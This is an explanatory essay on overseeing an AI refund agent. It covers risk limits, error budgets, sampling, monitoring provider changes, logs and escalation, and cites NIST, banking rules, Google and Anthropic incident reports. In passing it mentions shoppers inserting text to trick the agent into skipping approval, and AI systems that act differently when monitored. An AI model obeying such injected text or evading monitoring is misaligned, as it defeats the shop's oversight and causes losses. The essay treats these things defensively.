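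Approval also makes more sense when people have few actions to approve. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its developer platform appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent paused only for those, a person would review about 8 actions in every 1,000. Ou (2026), in *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight*, cites an experiment in which confirmation at irreversible points shortened tasks by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it to confirming everything or only the end result. These figures measure speed and preference, so they don't show that people caught more errors.

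Having users approve a plan at the start is another way to request their approval less often, and they do seem willing to reject plans. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A reviewer who approves "refund the customer for the kettle" hasn't checked the account number the agent enters ten steps later.

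The shop could therefore require approval only for large refunds. Suppose that 40 refunds a day are for 200 dollars or more, and that one of them is wrong and costs 250 dollars. A clerk who spends five minutes on each, with the order history and the warehouse's record of returns on the screen, needs 3 hours and 20 minutes a day, which costs 100 dollars. The review pays for itself if the clerk catches more than 40% of the wrong refunds. The other nine errors each day, worth 150 dollars in total, would go through without approval.

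## Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Letting smaller refunds through without approval may be sensible, but someone has to decide how much loss the shop will accept, and the clerk with the queue is a poor choice. In Map 1.5, NIST asks organizations to write down their risk tolerance, but a statement like "we accept a low level of refund errors" is too vague for staff or software to act on.

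### From a tolerance to a limit

A usable tolerance starts with a list of harms, because the shop may be relaxed about one and strict about another. For each harm, the managers choose a measure, a value that triggers a warning and a value at which the agent stops. They also name an owner who answers for the limit, and set a date to review it. With a review every six months, the shop's list might look like this:

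| Harm | Measure | Warning | Stop | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady losses from wrong refunds | Cost of wrong refunds over the past 30 days | 13,500 dollars | 15,000 dollars | Head of customer service |
| One very large wrong refund | Amount of each refund, before payment | 200 dollars (a clerk must approve) | 500 dollars (the agent can't pay more) | Finance director |
| A burst of false claims | Total payouts in an hour | 13,000 dollars | 14,000 dollars | Finance director |
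| Refusals of valid claims | Share of refusals that a clerk finds wrong in a weekly sample | 2% | 4% | Head of customer service |
| Unlawful discrimination | Refusal rates for different groups of shoppers | Any gap that staff can't explain | Evidence that the agent discriminates | Managing director |

The managers might have based the 15,000 dollars on what the clerks' mistakes used to cost. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) calls for this kind of baseline when AI replaces human work, though the baseline is hard to establish because AI systems do the work differently than people do.

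A limit of 15,000 dollars in 30 days allows losses of 500 dollars a day. At 40 dollars per wrong refund, that is 12.5 wrong refunds out of 2,000, or an error rate of at most 0.625%. This limit is tighter than the earlier example of 15 wrong refunds a day, which would have allowed losses of 18,000 dollars a month. At its present error rate of 0.5%, the agent loses 12,000 dollars a month, which is 3,000 dollars below the limit.

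The period over which losses are counted matters as much as the amount. An agent that averages ten wrong refunds a day will make 13 or more on about one day in five by chance. If the shop stopped the agent whenever a day's losses passed 500 dollars, it would stop a normally working agent every week. If the limit were an average of 500 dollars a day over seven days, chance alone would break it only about one week in 50, and over 30 days almost never. But a longer period delays the response to a real fault, which is one reason to have a separate warning level. This assumes that the shop knows about its wrong refunds, which it often won't.

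### Averages and single disasters

An error rate doesn't limit the damage from one mistake. A single wrong refund of 6,000 dollars would raise the month's losses from 12,000 to 18,000 dollars, well over the monthly limit, but the error rate would rise only from 0.5% to 0.502%. A manager who watched only the rate wouldn't notice. If each refund were capped at 500 dollars, it would take more than six extra 500-dollar errors to exceed that limit.

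The cap doesn't stop the agent from paying thousands of small false claims in a night, so the large shop, like the small one, also needs a ceiling on total payouts. If ordinary refunds average 40 dollars too, the agent normally pays out 10,000 dollars an hour. A ceiling of 14,000 dollars an hour would limit the extra payments to 4,000, giving staff 45 minutes before the month's spare 3,000 dollars ran out. The shop would have to raise the ceiling in January, when people return their Christmas presents.

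Engineers and bank supervisors both distinguish average performance from rare, serious failures. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in the company's book on service reliability, advises teams to ask whether a constant low rate of failures or an occasional complete outage would be worse for them, even if both produce the same number of errors. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the OCC's framework for examiners suggests that banks monitor both an AI system's average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

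### Harms without a price

The shop can weigh the cost of wrong refunds against wages because it gains and loses the money itself. Suppose instead that the agent refuses valid claims more often when a shopper has a foreign-sounding name, and that this saves the shop 3,000 dollars a month. The managers can't use that saving to justify the harm, because no saving makes unlawful discrimination legal. Morrison Foerster notes that, under the OCC's framework, using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. Discrimination also harms the same people repeatedly, whereas a random error could affect anyone.

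The shop can decide to accept no discrimination, but it can't promise that none will occur. NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the effort takes resources from more serious risks. The shop can instead promise to investigate any gap in refusal rates between groups. A gap doesn't prove discrimination, since the groups may buy different goods. If the investigation does find discrimination, the agent stops refusing claims until someone has fixed the problem.

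Google's engineers treat privacy in a similar way. If a contacts app sometimes fails to show profile pictures, they fix the problem while the app keeps running. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers investigate, however few requests went wrong.

### Why NIST gives no number

NIST doesn't prescribe a tolerance for any of these harms. It says that acceptable risk depends heavily on the context and the particular use, that organisations have different priorities and resources, and that tolerances will probably change as systems, policies and norms do. NIST's *Attributes of the AI RMF* likewise says the framework should offer a catalogue of outcomes and approaches rather than one-size-fits-all requirements. Where a law or an industry guideline already defines acceptable risk, organisations should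 follow it. Elsewhere they should define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves.

These are good reasons not to give the shop and the tax office the same number. But NIST doesn't say how to tell a reasonable tolerance from one chosen for convenience. It also concedes that where people haven't worked out how to specify a tolerance, a risk-management framework may not yet be easy to apply.

NIST's Playbook, in a copy on myctrl.tools, suggests that organisations identify a maximum risk tolerance above which they won't deploy a system, or will retire it early. NIST also wants a broad set of interested parties to inform the decision to deploy. At the tax office, those parties would presumably include taxpayers, who could give their views but not vote on the decision.

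### How banks set their limits

Banks have long put such decisions in writing. *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, starts with a bank's risk capacity. This is the most risk the bank can take with its present resources before it breaches legal requirements or its obligations to customers and others. Its risk appetite is the amount and kinds of risk it is willing to take within that capacity. Risk limits divide the appetite among business lines and types of risk. If a loss of 200,000 dollars would leave the shop unable to pay its suppliers, that is its capacity, and the refund agent's 15,000 dollars a month is one part of a much smaller appetite.

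A bank's board of directors approves its written statement of risk appetite, and senior executives turn it into limits for each business line. Under the OCC's guidelines for large US banks (2023), the board or its risk committee reviews the statement at least once a year. A risk department that no business unit controls compares the bank's actual risks with the statement and reports at least quarterly. When a unit breaks a limit, the bank grades the breach by severity, informs the right people and describes in writing how it will resolve the problem. The guidelines also call for consequences that reflect the size and frequency of the breaches.

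The guidelines cover banks with at least 50 billion dollars in assets. The OCC (2025) has proposed raising that threshold to 700 billion dollars, as Mendez (2025) reported in *OCC OKs Heightened Standards For Large Insured National Banks*. As of 2 December 2026, the OCC's list of bulletins for the year included no final version of the proposal (OCC, 2026).

The shop can copy the separation of roles without setting up a risk department. The head of customer service saves money when the agent runs unattended, so someone in finance should count the wrong refunds.

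US regulators also have guidance on the statistical models that banks use, for example to estimate which borrowers will default. From 2011 the main text was a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. Under this guidance, a bank compares a model's output with what happened. If the errors keep falling outside the performance thresholds the bank has set, it may need to adjust or rebuild the model. The bank should do this even for a vendor's model whose code it can't see. It should also have the model examined by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get it changed.

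However, SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it wouldn't apply to the refund agent even if a bank bought it. It tells banks to rely on their own risk management and governance for such systems. The OCC's framework for examiners covers agents, but it isn't binding either and leaves the thresholds to each bank.

It is less clear how well risk appetite statements work. The FSB acknowledged that effective frameworks were still not in wide use in 2011, three years after the financial crisis. Its principles set out what supervisors want from banks but don't test whether banks with such statements lose less money.

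### Error budgets

Software companies have a more mechanical method. Google's reliability engineers set a target for a service, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the share of requests that may fail. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) applies this method to an invented online game. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 of them may fail. If more fail, the team halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must review what went wrong and give at least one repair the highest priority. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation, and the policy has a date for its own review.

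Google judged developers on how fast they released new features and reliability engineers on how rarely the service failed, so the balance between speed and caution could depend on who negotiated better. It introduced error budgets to settle this recurring argument. Product managers set the reliability target, a monitoring system counts the failures, and both sides know in advance what happens when the budget runs out. Google says this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

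For the shop, an error rate of 0.625% over four weeks gives a budget of 350 wrong refunds out of 56,000. The agent makes 280 in an ordinary four weeks, which leaves 70, or 20% of the budget. Any incident large enough to require a review under Thurgood's rule would therefore use up the rest of the budget. The shop would do better to review smaller incidents, perhaps those with at least 20 wrong refunds from the same cause.

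When the budget refills also matters. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* allows a team to resume changes when the service has regained some of its budget or when a new month begins. If the budget reset each calendar month, the shop could use it up on 31 March and have a full one the next morning, with the fault still there. The limit in the shop's table avoids this by always covering the past 30 days. But with a rolling period, Google Cloud (2018) points out, an outage that uses up a month's budget in one day could freeze changes for a whole month. It suggests that a team that finds this unacceptable should at least slow its releases drastically.

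The biggest difference is what the company halts. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of Google's outages to changes, so freezing changes removes the most common cause while the service keeps running. The refund agent can start failing without any change by the shop, because fraudsters have found a phrase that tricks it or the provider has updated the model. The agent would keep paying refunds even if the shop froze its own changes, so the shop should reduce the agent's powers when its budget runs out, for instance by having the agent draft refunds for clerks to pay.

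### Which actions wait for a person

A risk tolerance also helps decide which actions need approval. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), sorts an agent's actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely. Medium-risk actions go ahead, but the software notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. AWS recommends writing the tiers as rules that separate software enforces before the agent can act.

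At the shop, refunds under 50 dollars to the card that paid for the order might go through without involving a clerk. For refunds from 50 to just under 200 dollars, a clerk might get a notification and could follow up on odd ones while the shop still has some chance of getting the money back. Refunds of 200 dollars or more would wait for approval. Any refund to a new bank account would also wait, because that money is much harder to recover. The rules should apply to the total a shopper is refunded for an order, or the agent could pay 300 dollars as two 150-dollar refunds without approval.

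AWS supplies the tiers but not the amounts, which depend on the shop's tolerance for losses. Without any approvals, the agent loses an average of 400 dollars a day, including 250 from the one wrong refund above 200 dollars. The shop could therefore stay within a limit of 500 dollars a day on average without requiring approval for large refunds. If the managers lowered the monthly limit to 9,000 dollars, or 300 a day, the clerk would have to stop at least 40% of the large wrong refunds. At 4,500 dollars a month, or 150 a day, a clerk who stopped all of them would only just keep losses within the limit, and the shop would need to review smaller refunds too or find a better agent.

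### Can the provider choose the values?

A provider can build everything in the shop's table, including the cap, the hourly ceiling, the warnings and the approval rules. It could also fill in the numbers, and in practice it will for many customers. The owner of a shop with 20 refunds a day will probably keep the default settings, so the provider should choose them as carefully as if they were permanent.

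Google's experience with its internal customers suggests that a provider shouldn't impose one level of risk on everyone. Many of its teams store data in a system called Bigtable. Some need an immediate answer to every request, so they want the queue of waiting requests to be almost always empty. Others run large analyses and want the queue never to be empty, so that the machines are always busy. No single setting suits both groups, and making the whole system extremely reliable would usually cost far too much. Google therefore offers separate levels of service and lets each team choose. The cheaper level may cost 10% to 50% as much as the faster one.

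A provider of refund agents could likewise offer a cautious setting and a fast one, and tell customers how many errors and hours of review to expect from each.

I find this convincing where the customer pays for its own mistakes, as the shop does when it refunds too much, but much less so when the agent refunds too little. If it refuses 20 valid 40-dollar claims a day, shoppers lose 800 dollars a day and the shop keeps the money. A tolerance that counted only the shop's losses would reward the managers for making the agent stricter, so the table has a separate row for refusals. The problem is worse at a tax office, because families can't go elsewhere as shoppers can.

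NIST recognises that the people an AI system harms aren't always its users. The FSB asks banks to take customers' interests into account when they set limits, but the bank still decides how much weight those interests get. When the people who decide how much risk is acceptable gain from errors that harm others, there is a good case for a minimum standard that they can't lower.

In banking, rules on capital and liquidity restrict how much risk a bank can take, and the board chooses its risk appetite within those limits. The Financial Stability Board says a bank shouldn't just adopt the regulatory limits as its own. Similarly, a law could set a maximum rate of wrongly refused tax refunds, and each office could choose a lower one.

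The draft European standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May. It would require AI providers to set objective criteria for how much risk to health, safety and fundamental rights is acceptable, and to judge the remaining risk against them. It doesn't cover an organisation's own risks, so the shop would still decide for itself about its 15,000 dollars. But the provider of the recruitment agent would have to decide how much risk of unfair rejection is acceptable for applicants.

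So under the draft, a provider chooses some of the values. CEN-CENELEC, like NIST, does not specify acceptable levels of risk, and a provider that wants to sell its agent has a reason to set lenient ones. The draft's annexes on the evidence behind the criteria and on fundamental rights should make a very lax choice harder to defend, but neither gives applicants a say in it.

Fixed legal numbers have problems too. A maximum error rate that is strict enough for rent money may be needlessly strict for kettles, and if lawmakers set it too low, the tax office may have to keep a slower process that makes more mistakes. Minimum standards for the controls avoid much of this. For example, a law or a provider could require a cap on each payment the agent makes and let the customer set the amount. The software could be designed not to start until a named manager has entered limits for both wrong refusals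 and wrong payments. The tax office could still choose bad limits, but taxpayers could ask who chose them.

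## Who can see what the system is doing?

A monthly limit of $15,000 is useful only if someone at the shop knows how much the wrong refunds cost. The agent doesn't label its mistakes, so a wrong refund looks like any other payment until someone disputes it or it conflicts with another record.

Monitoring has to turn those payment records into an alarm. At the shop, it might work like this:

1. The software records each refund along with its context: the shopper's message, the order, the amount, the account, and the versions of the model and its instructions. Without the context, someone who looks a month later can't tell whether the agent misread the order or the order record was wrong.
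2. Managers choose what to measure, starting with the harms for which they have set limits.
3. Staff take these measurements for a few weeks while the agent is working normally. This gives them a baseline of, say, ten wrong refunds a day and 10,000 dollars an hour in payouts.
4. A clerk checks a random sample of refunds against the order history and the warehouse's records.
5. Someone in finance estimates the month's losses from the sample and compares them with the warning level and the limit that the managers have set.
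6. If the losses pass either value, finance alerts a named person, who decides what to do.

Software can do most of the recording and comparing. Checking the sample takes the most labour, and if the clerk does it badly, finance will compare the wrong number with the limit.

### Finding out which refunds were wrong

To check a refund, the clerk needs to know whether it was correct, and the shop often finds that out late or not at all. A shopper whose money went to someone else will complain within days, but the shop may not notice that a kettle was never sent back until a stocktake months later. If a shopper lied about a broken kettle and the shop never asked for it back, the shop may never find out. Complaints also give a skewed picture, because people complain about refunds they didn't get but rarely about refunds they didn't deserve. The recruitment agent is harder to check, because the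 shop never learns how the rejected applicants would have done the job.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, quote other researchers who say that correct answers for systems in use are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

The shop can also track measures that don't require knowing the right answer, such as the number of refunds per hour, their average size or the share that go to new bank accounts. These are available immediately but ambiguous. If refunds for one kettle triple, fraudsters may have found a way to trick the agent, or the manufacturer may have shipped a bad batch.

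Another difficulty is drift, a gradual or sudden change in how well a system performs or in the cases it has to handle. After Christmas, the agent handles more gift returns without a receipt. If the shop cuts its returns period from 60 days to 30, an agent that still allows 60 starts making mistakes even though it hasn't changed. The provider may also update the model. Shoppers learn which phrases get them money, and clerks come to trust the agent more.

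Drift makes a baseline go out of date, but updating the baseline can hide a gradual rise in errors. Suppose the error rate starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.05 percentage points a month. After a year it will be 1.1%, but staff who compare each month only with the one before will never see much of a difference. The monthly limit is fixed and works out at an error rate of 0.625%, so the agent would exceed it in the third month, though the shop would have to measure the rate precisely enough to notice.

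### How many refunds to check

If a share *p* of refunds are wrong and the clerk checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong refund is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 0.5% of refunds are wrong, a clerk who checks 20 has about a 10% chance of finding a mistake. For a 95% chance, the clerk needs to check 598, which takes 30 days at 20 a day.

Finding one error doesn't settle whether the agent is within its limit. Suppose the clerk checks 480 refunds and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 0.625%, that would happen slightly less than 5% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. But an agent with the usual error rate of 0.5% would get through 480 checks without an error only about 9% of the time. In the other 91% of cases, the clerk would find at least one error, and the shop couldn't confirm that the agent is within its limit even though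 it is.

The shop could use a larger sample and allow some errors in it, but it would then have to distinguish an error rate of 0.5% from one of 0.625%, a difference of one wrong refund in 800. To have an 80% chance of passing an agent with the lower rate, and no more than a 5% chance of passing one with the higher rate, it would need to check about 23,000 refunds, or everything the agent does in eleven and a half days. At five minutes each, the checks would take more than 1,900 hours and cost 57,500 dollars, nearly four times the monthly losses they are meant to limit.

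Small samples are more useful for noticing a big change. Suppose the clerk checks 20 refunds a day and finance investigates whenever at least three in a week are wrong. With an error rate of 0.5%, chance alone triggers an investigation in about 3% of weeks. If the rate jumps to 2%, that rises to about 53% of weeks, so the shop has a 78% chance of noticing within two weeks. That is still too slow, because the extra errors cost 1,200 dollars a day and would use up the month's spare 3,000 dollars in two and a half days. The shop therefore also needs faster signs, such as hourly payouts and complaints, even though they are harder to interpret.

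All of these figures assume that the clerk recognises every wrong refund. A clerk who recognises only 60% of them needs to check about 1,000 refunds for a 95% chance of finding one. If that clerk finds no errors in 480 checks, the result supports only the conclusion that the error rate is below about 1%. The clerk also has to choose the refunds at random. Picking the suspicious ones will turn up more mistakes, but the shop can't work out the overall error rate from them.

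### What practitioners told NIST

The report by Rao and colleagues, which NIST numbers AI 800-4, came out in March 2026 and covers these problems across many kinds of AI system. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025. One was for 33 experts from federal agencies, one was for 26 outside experts, and 157 people attended a larger one with NIST's AI Consortium. (The report gives the total as over 250, although these figures add up to 216.) The team also reviewed 87 papers. It then sorted what people had said and written into six categories of monitoring:

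| Category | Question | Main gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Setting baselines and thresholds, comparing models, detecting drift, a lack of correct answers, the effort of tracking results over long periods |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many systems, indirect costs such as human labour |
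| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other, little knowledge of who the users are and what they want, the effort of collecting feedback |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Detecting systems that behave deceptively, for example by acting differently when monitored |
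| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and other rules? | A complicated policy landscape, little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit, harms too thinly spread for incident records, downstream effects of models that anyone can download |

Rao and colleagues also found problems common to all six categories. Monitoring has few trusted standards, and attendees said it is often unclear what to measure or what to do about an anomaly. Measures that suit one use may not suit another, which makes it hard to build general tools. Companies share little information about incidents, and outsiders can't see much of how a model works. Vendors release new features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them. Customers may not want to pay for monitoring, and the experts it needs are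 hard to hire.

Human factors, which include how people and AI systems perform together, made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected this area.

The report leaves open who should monitor, who should remedy incidents, and how to lighten the burden on the customer. One attendee asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Another asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous. Practitioners were still asking who should monitor AI systems in production more than two years after NIST, in its own framework, had asked organisations to do so.

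Rao and colleagues report what practitioners and researchers think. They didn't measure how many organisations monitor their systems or how well they do it. People who attend a workshop on monitoring also probably know more about it than most deployers do. The report is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

### What each side knows

Who should monitor depends partly on who has the information. The provider and the shop each see things that the other can't:

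| Information | Provider | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model, its instructions or the servers | Knows what it changed and when | Learns of them from notices or from their effects |
| The agent's actions | May see them at every customer, if contracts allow | Sees only its own |
| Whether a refund was right | Rarely knows, because it can't look in the warehouse | Often finds out, sometimes months later |
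| Consequences | Hears about those that customers report | Has the complaints, the losses and the stocktake |
| Local rules | Knows what the shop has told it | Knows this week's sale and last week's exception |
| Patterns across customers | Can notice the same trick at 50 shops | Can't tell whether other shops have the same problem |

If the provider built its agent on another company's model, that company sees even less of the shop than the provider does. Anthropic, for example, can study how thousands of customers' agents use tools through its public API, which lets other software use its models. But in its research on agents, it had to analyse those actions one at a time and couldn't reconstruct the longer sequences they belonged to. It might see a 60-dollar refund without being able to connect it with the nine other refunds that the same agent had just sent to the same account.

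The provider can collect a large sample much faster than any single shop. A small shop that checks ten refunds a week needs 60 weeks to reach 598 checks and could not realistically reach 23,000. If 1,000 small shops use the same agent and each checks ten refunds a week, they make 10,000 checks a week, so the provider could collect 23,000 in less than three weeks. It could then confirm an average error rate that no single shop could confirm from its own checks.

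But a serious problem at one shop may barely change the average. If the agent misreads one shop's returns policy and its error rate there rises from 0.5% to 10%, the average across all 1,000 shops rises only to about 0.51%. That shop's owner is more likely to notice than the provider, because wrong refunds there go from one every ten days to two a day.

I think this settles part of the disagreement. The shop has to judge whether its refunds are right, because it has the evidence, and the provider has to combine the results and look for common causes. Neither can do the other's part well. But this depends on the provider passing on bad news. Attendees at NIST's workshops complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary, so the shop should keep its own count of wrong refunds.

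### When the provider changes the system

The provider's changes are the hardest thing for a customer to see, and a case from spring 2026 shows that the provider can miss their effects too. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes made its coding agent worse for some users and also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit other companies can use to build their own agents.

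On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons about a task, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 26 March, it released a change meant to save users money by deleting the model's older reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning at every turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. When it later ran a broader set of tests, the instruction lowered performance by 3% on one of them. The company had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

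Anthropic knew what it had changed but still took weeks to connect the changes with the complaints. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated changes, one of them an internal-only experiment, made the bug hard to reproduce. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like part of the usual mix of good and bad feedback. The company says it was able to find the faults because users sent in specific examples.

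Customers could see that Claude Code had got worse, but not why. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives first attributed the problems to changes made to reduce delays and respond to feedback about usage, and said that Anthropic had listed both in its public record of updates. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which is the effect of one instruction on one test. But it suggests that customers who measure their own results can notice a decline without waiting for the provider to explain it.

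Advance notice of updates helps, but it wouldn't have been enough here because Anthropic could announce the change it meant to make on 26 March, but not a bug it didn't know about. A customer therefore has to test at regular intervals as well as after each announced update.

Outsiders can detect some changes very cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where companies offer particular models to other software. The researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to various first words of its reply. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that someone has changed the model or the equipment it runs on. The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 companies, and none at OpenAI. When they asked four companies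 about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

The hourly test costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through the gateway OpenRouter disclose the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It uses prompts for which two first words of the response are almost equally likely, so a tiny change to the model can make one of them appear nearly every time. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. The hosting company Together AI confirmed one of these changes in its public record of updates, which said it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

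Neither test shows a customer whether a change is harmful. Both would also have found nothing if run on Anthropic's API in spring 2026, because the faults were in the products built around the model and did not affect the API.

The shop needs to test the whole agent. It could keep 200 old refund requests with known right answers and have the agent decide them again every night without issuing any refunds. The provider would have to supply a test mode for this. If an update altered 2% of the agent's decisions, at least one of the 200 would have a 98% chance of coming out differently. An AI system can also give different answers to the same request when nothing has changed, so the shop would first have to learn how often that happens. Old requests won't reveal a trick that fraudsters invented last week, so the clerk's daily sample is still necessary.

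### Scattered logs

When errors rise, someone has to trace them, and a single refund leaves records in many places. The chat software has the shopper's message, the provider has the agent's steps, the payment company has the transfer, and the warehouse has the record of the returned kettle. If each system identifies the case differently, the clerk may spend most of those five minutes matching an email address to an order number. A shared case number would avoid this, but the agent can pass one along only if the provider has built it to do so.

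Two standards in development could make AI system logs more uniform. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, refers to that standard and adapts logging to the EU AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, wrote in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment.

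Like the draft standard on human oversight, the European draft on logging is mainly for providers. Separate clauses cover events that help the provider monitor its product after the sale and events that help the deployer monitor the system in operation. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as its performance or data, from changes around it, such as its users or environment. A log that covered both would help trace drift. If errors rose, the shop could check whether the provider had recently updated the model or the shop's managers had changed the returns policy. But the Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, so the refund agent's provider could probably ignore the standard unless customers asked for it.

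### What the provider may read

The logs that are most useful for finding a fault are also the most private. A refund request may include a name, an address, bank details and a photograph of someone's kitchen. Rao and colleagues cite a paper warning that companies may be unable to share such records legally without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Removing names isn't always enough, since the time and details of a transaction can sometimes identify a person.

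Privacy rules can slow repairs. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. In the worst hour, the company sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore couldn't examine many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. The company's tests didn't show the decline either, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

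Customers would have had trouble identifying the problem by comparing their experiences, because the rate of misrouting depended on where they bought the model. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A customer on Google's service could honestly have told one who bought directly from Anthropic that nothing was wrong.

The shop can get help from the provider without handing over every conversation. It could send daily totals showing that errors had risen, along with a few failed cases that shoppers had agreed to share. If a shopper refused, a clerk could recreate the request with an invented name and a different photograph of a broken kettle, and check that the agent still got it wrong. The shop could then add the invented request to its nightly test.

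## Who has the authority and time to intervene?

If the nightly test fails at three in the morning, the software can alert someone within seconds. The alert achieves little unless that person is free to deal with it and is allowed to stop the agent without first finding a manager. An escalation path specifies in advance who receives each kind of problem, what they may decide, and who takes over if they don't answer.

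Some organisations can name the people who oversee their AI systems but can't show what authority those people have. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma describes assessing about a dozen organisations that use AI. The Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversight, and teams often offer an organisational chart as proof. Sharma wants to see a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, the event that triggers a review, the escalation path and a record of what happened. Many organisations can't produce an escalation path. Sharma's list is a good start, though it draws on one consultant's clients rather than a survey.

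### A path for the refund agent

An escalation path begins with triggers, which can be limits the shop has already set, such as 13,000 dollars of payouts in an hour. IMDA would add unusual behaviour, such as a delivery agent picking a route twice as long as the median. Staff should also be able to escalate something just because it looks wrong.

The shop already sorts refunds by fixed rules. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* gives a reason not to use a language model instead, which is that text in a request could manipulate the model. For example, a shopper might write that a refund is routine and needs no approval.

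Here is how the shop might handle three triggers:

| | A refund of 200 to 500 dollars | Payouts above 13,000 dollars in an hour | Three wrong refunds in a week's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes first to | Refunds clerk | Shift supervisor | Finance analyst |
| May decide alone | To approve or reject it | To halt the agent | To make refunds of 50 dollars or more wait for a clerk |
| Moves up when | The clerk suspects fraud | The supervisor halts the agent or can't explain the payouts | Nobody has found the cause after two days |
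| Moves up to | Shift supervisor | Finance director | Head of customer service |
| Cover for absence | Second clerk | Duty manager | Another analyst |
| Time to answer | 30 minutes | 10 minutes, then 5 for the cover | One working day |
| Meanwhile, the agent | Holds the refund and tells the shopper | Keeps paying, but stops at 14,000 dollars | Keeps working within its usual limits |

How long people have to respond depends on how fast the damage grows. Suppose fraudsters add $4,000 an hour to the normal $10,000. The hourly total passes $13,000 after 45 minutes and $14,000 after an hour, so people have 15 minutes to act before the agent stops by itself, and giving the supervisor an hour to respond would be pointless.

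Software can enforce these deadlines. In the set-up AWS describes, if the first reviewer doesn't respond in time, the software can notify a second reviewer, pass the case to management or fall back on a safe action, usually blocking the operation. Without a time limit, the agent may wait indefinitely.

The clerk operates the system and decides individual cases. The supervisor may halt it without permission. The finance director, who is responsible for the hourly limit, accepts the risk of switching it back on. The provider's contact can find out whether an update caused the trouble, but has no say in how much money the shop is willing to lose.

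These powers are separate because halting should be easier than restarting. Restarting too soon can repeat the loss, which is worse than delaying some refunds with a needless halt. In the shop with 20 refunds a day, the owner is clerk, supervisor and finance director, so the daily cap has to limit losses while the owner sleeps.

### How quickly a queue builds up

A 30-minute deadline is realistic only if the reviewer has time to spare. Suppose cases arrive at random, λ an hour on average, and one reviewer can handle μ an hour on average, with some cases taking much longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision, in hours, is:

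1 / (μ − λ)

For a reviewer who can handle 30 cases an hour, this gives:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number of undecided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 25 | 83% | 12 minutes | 5 |
| 28 | 93% | 30 minutes | 14 |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 29 |
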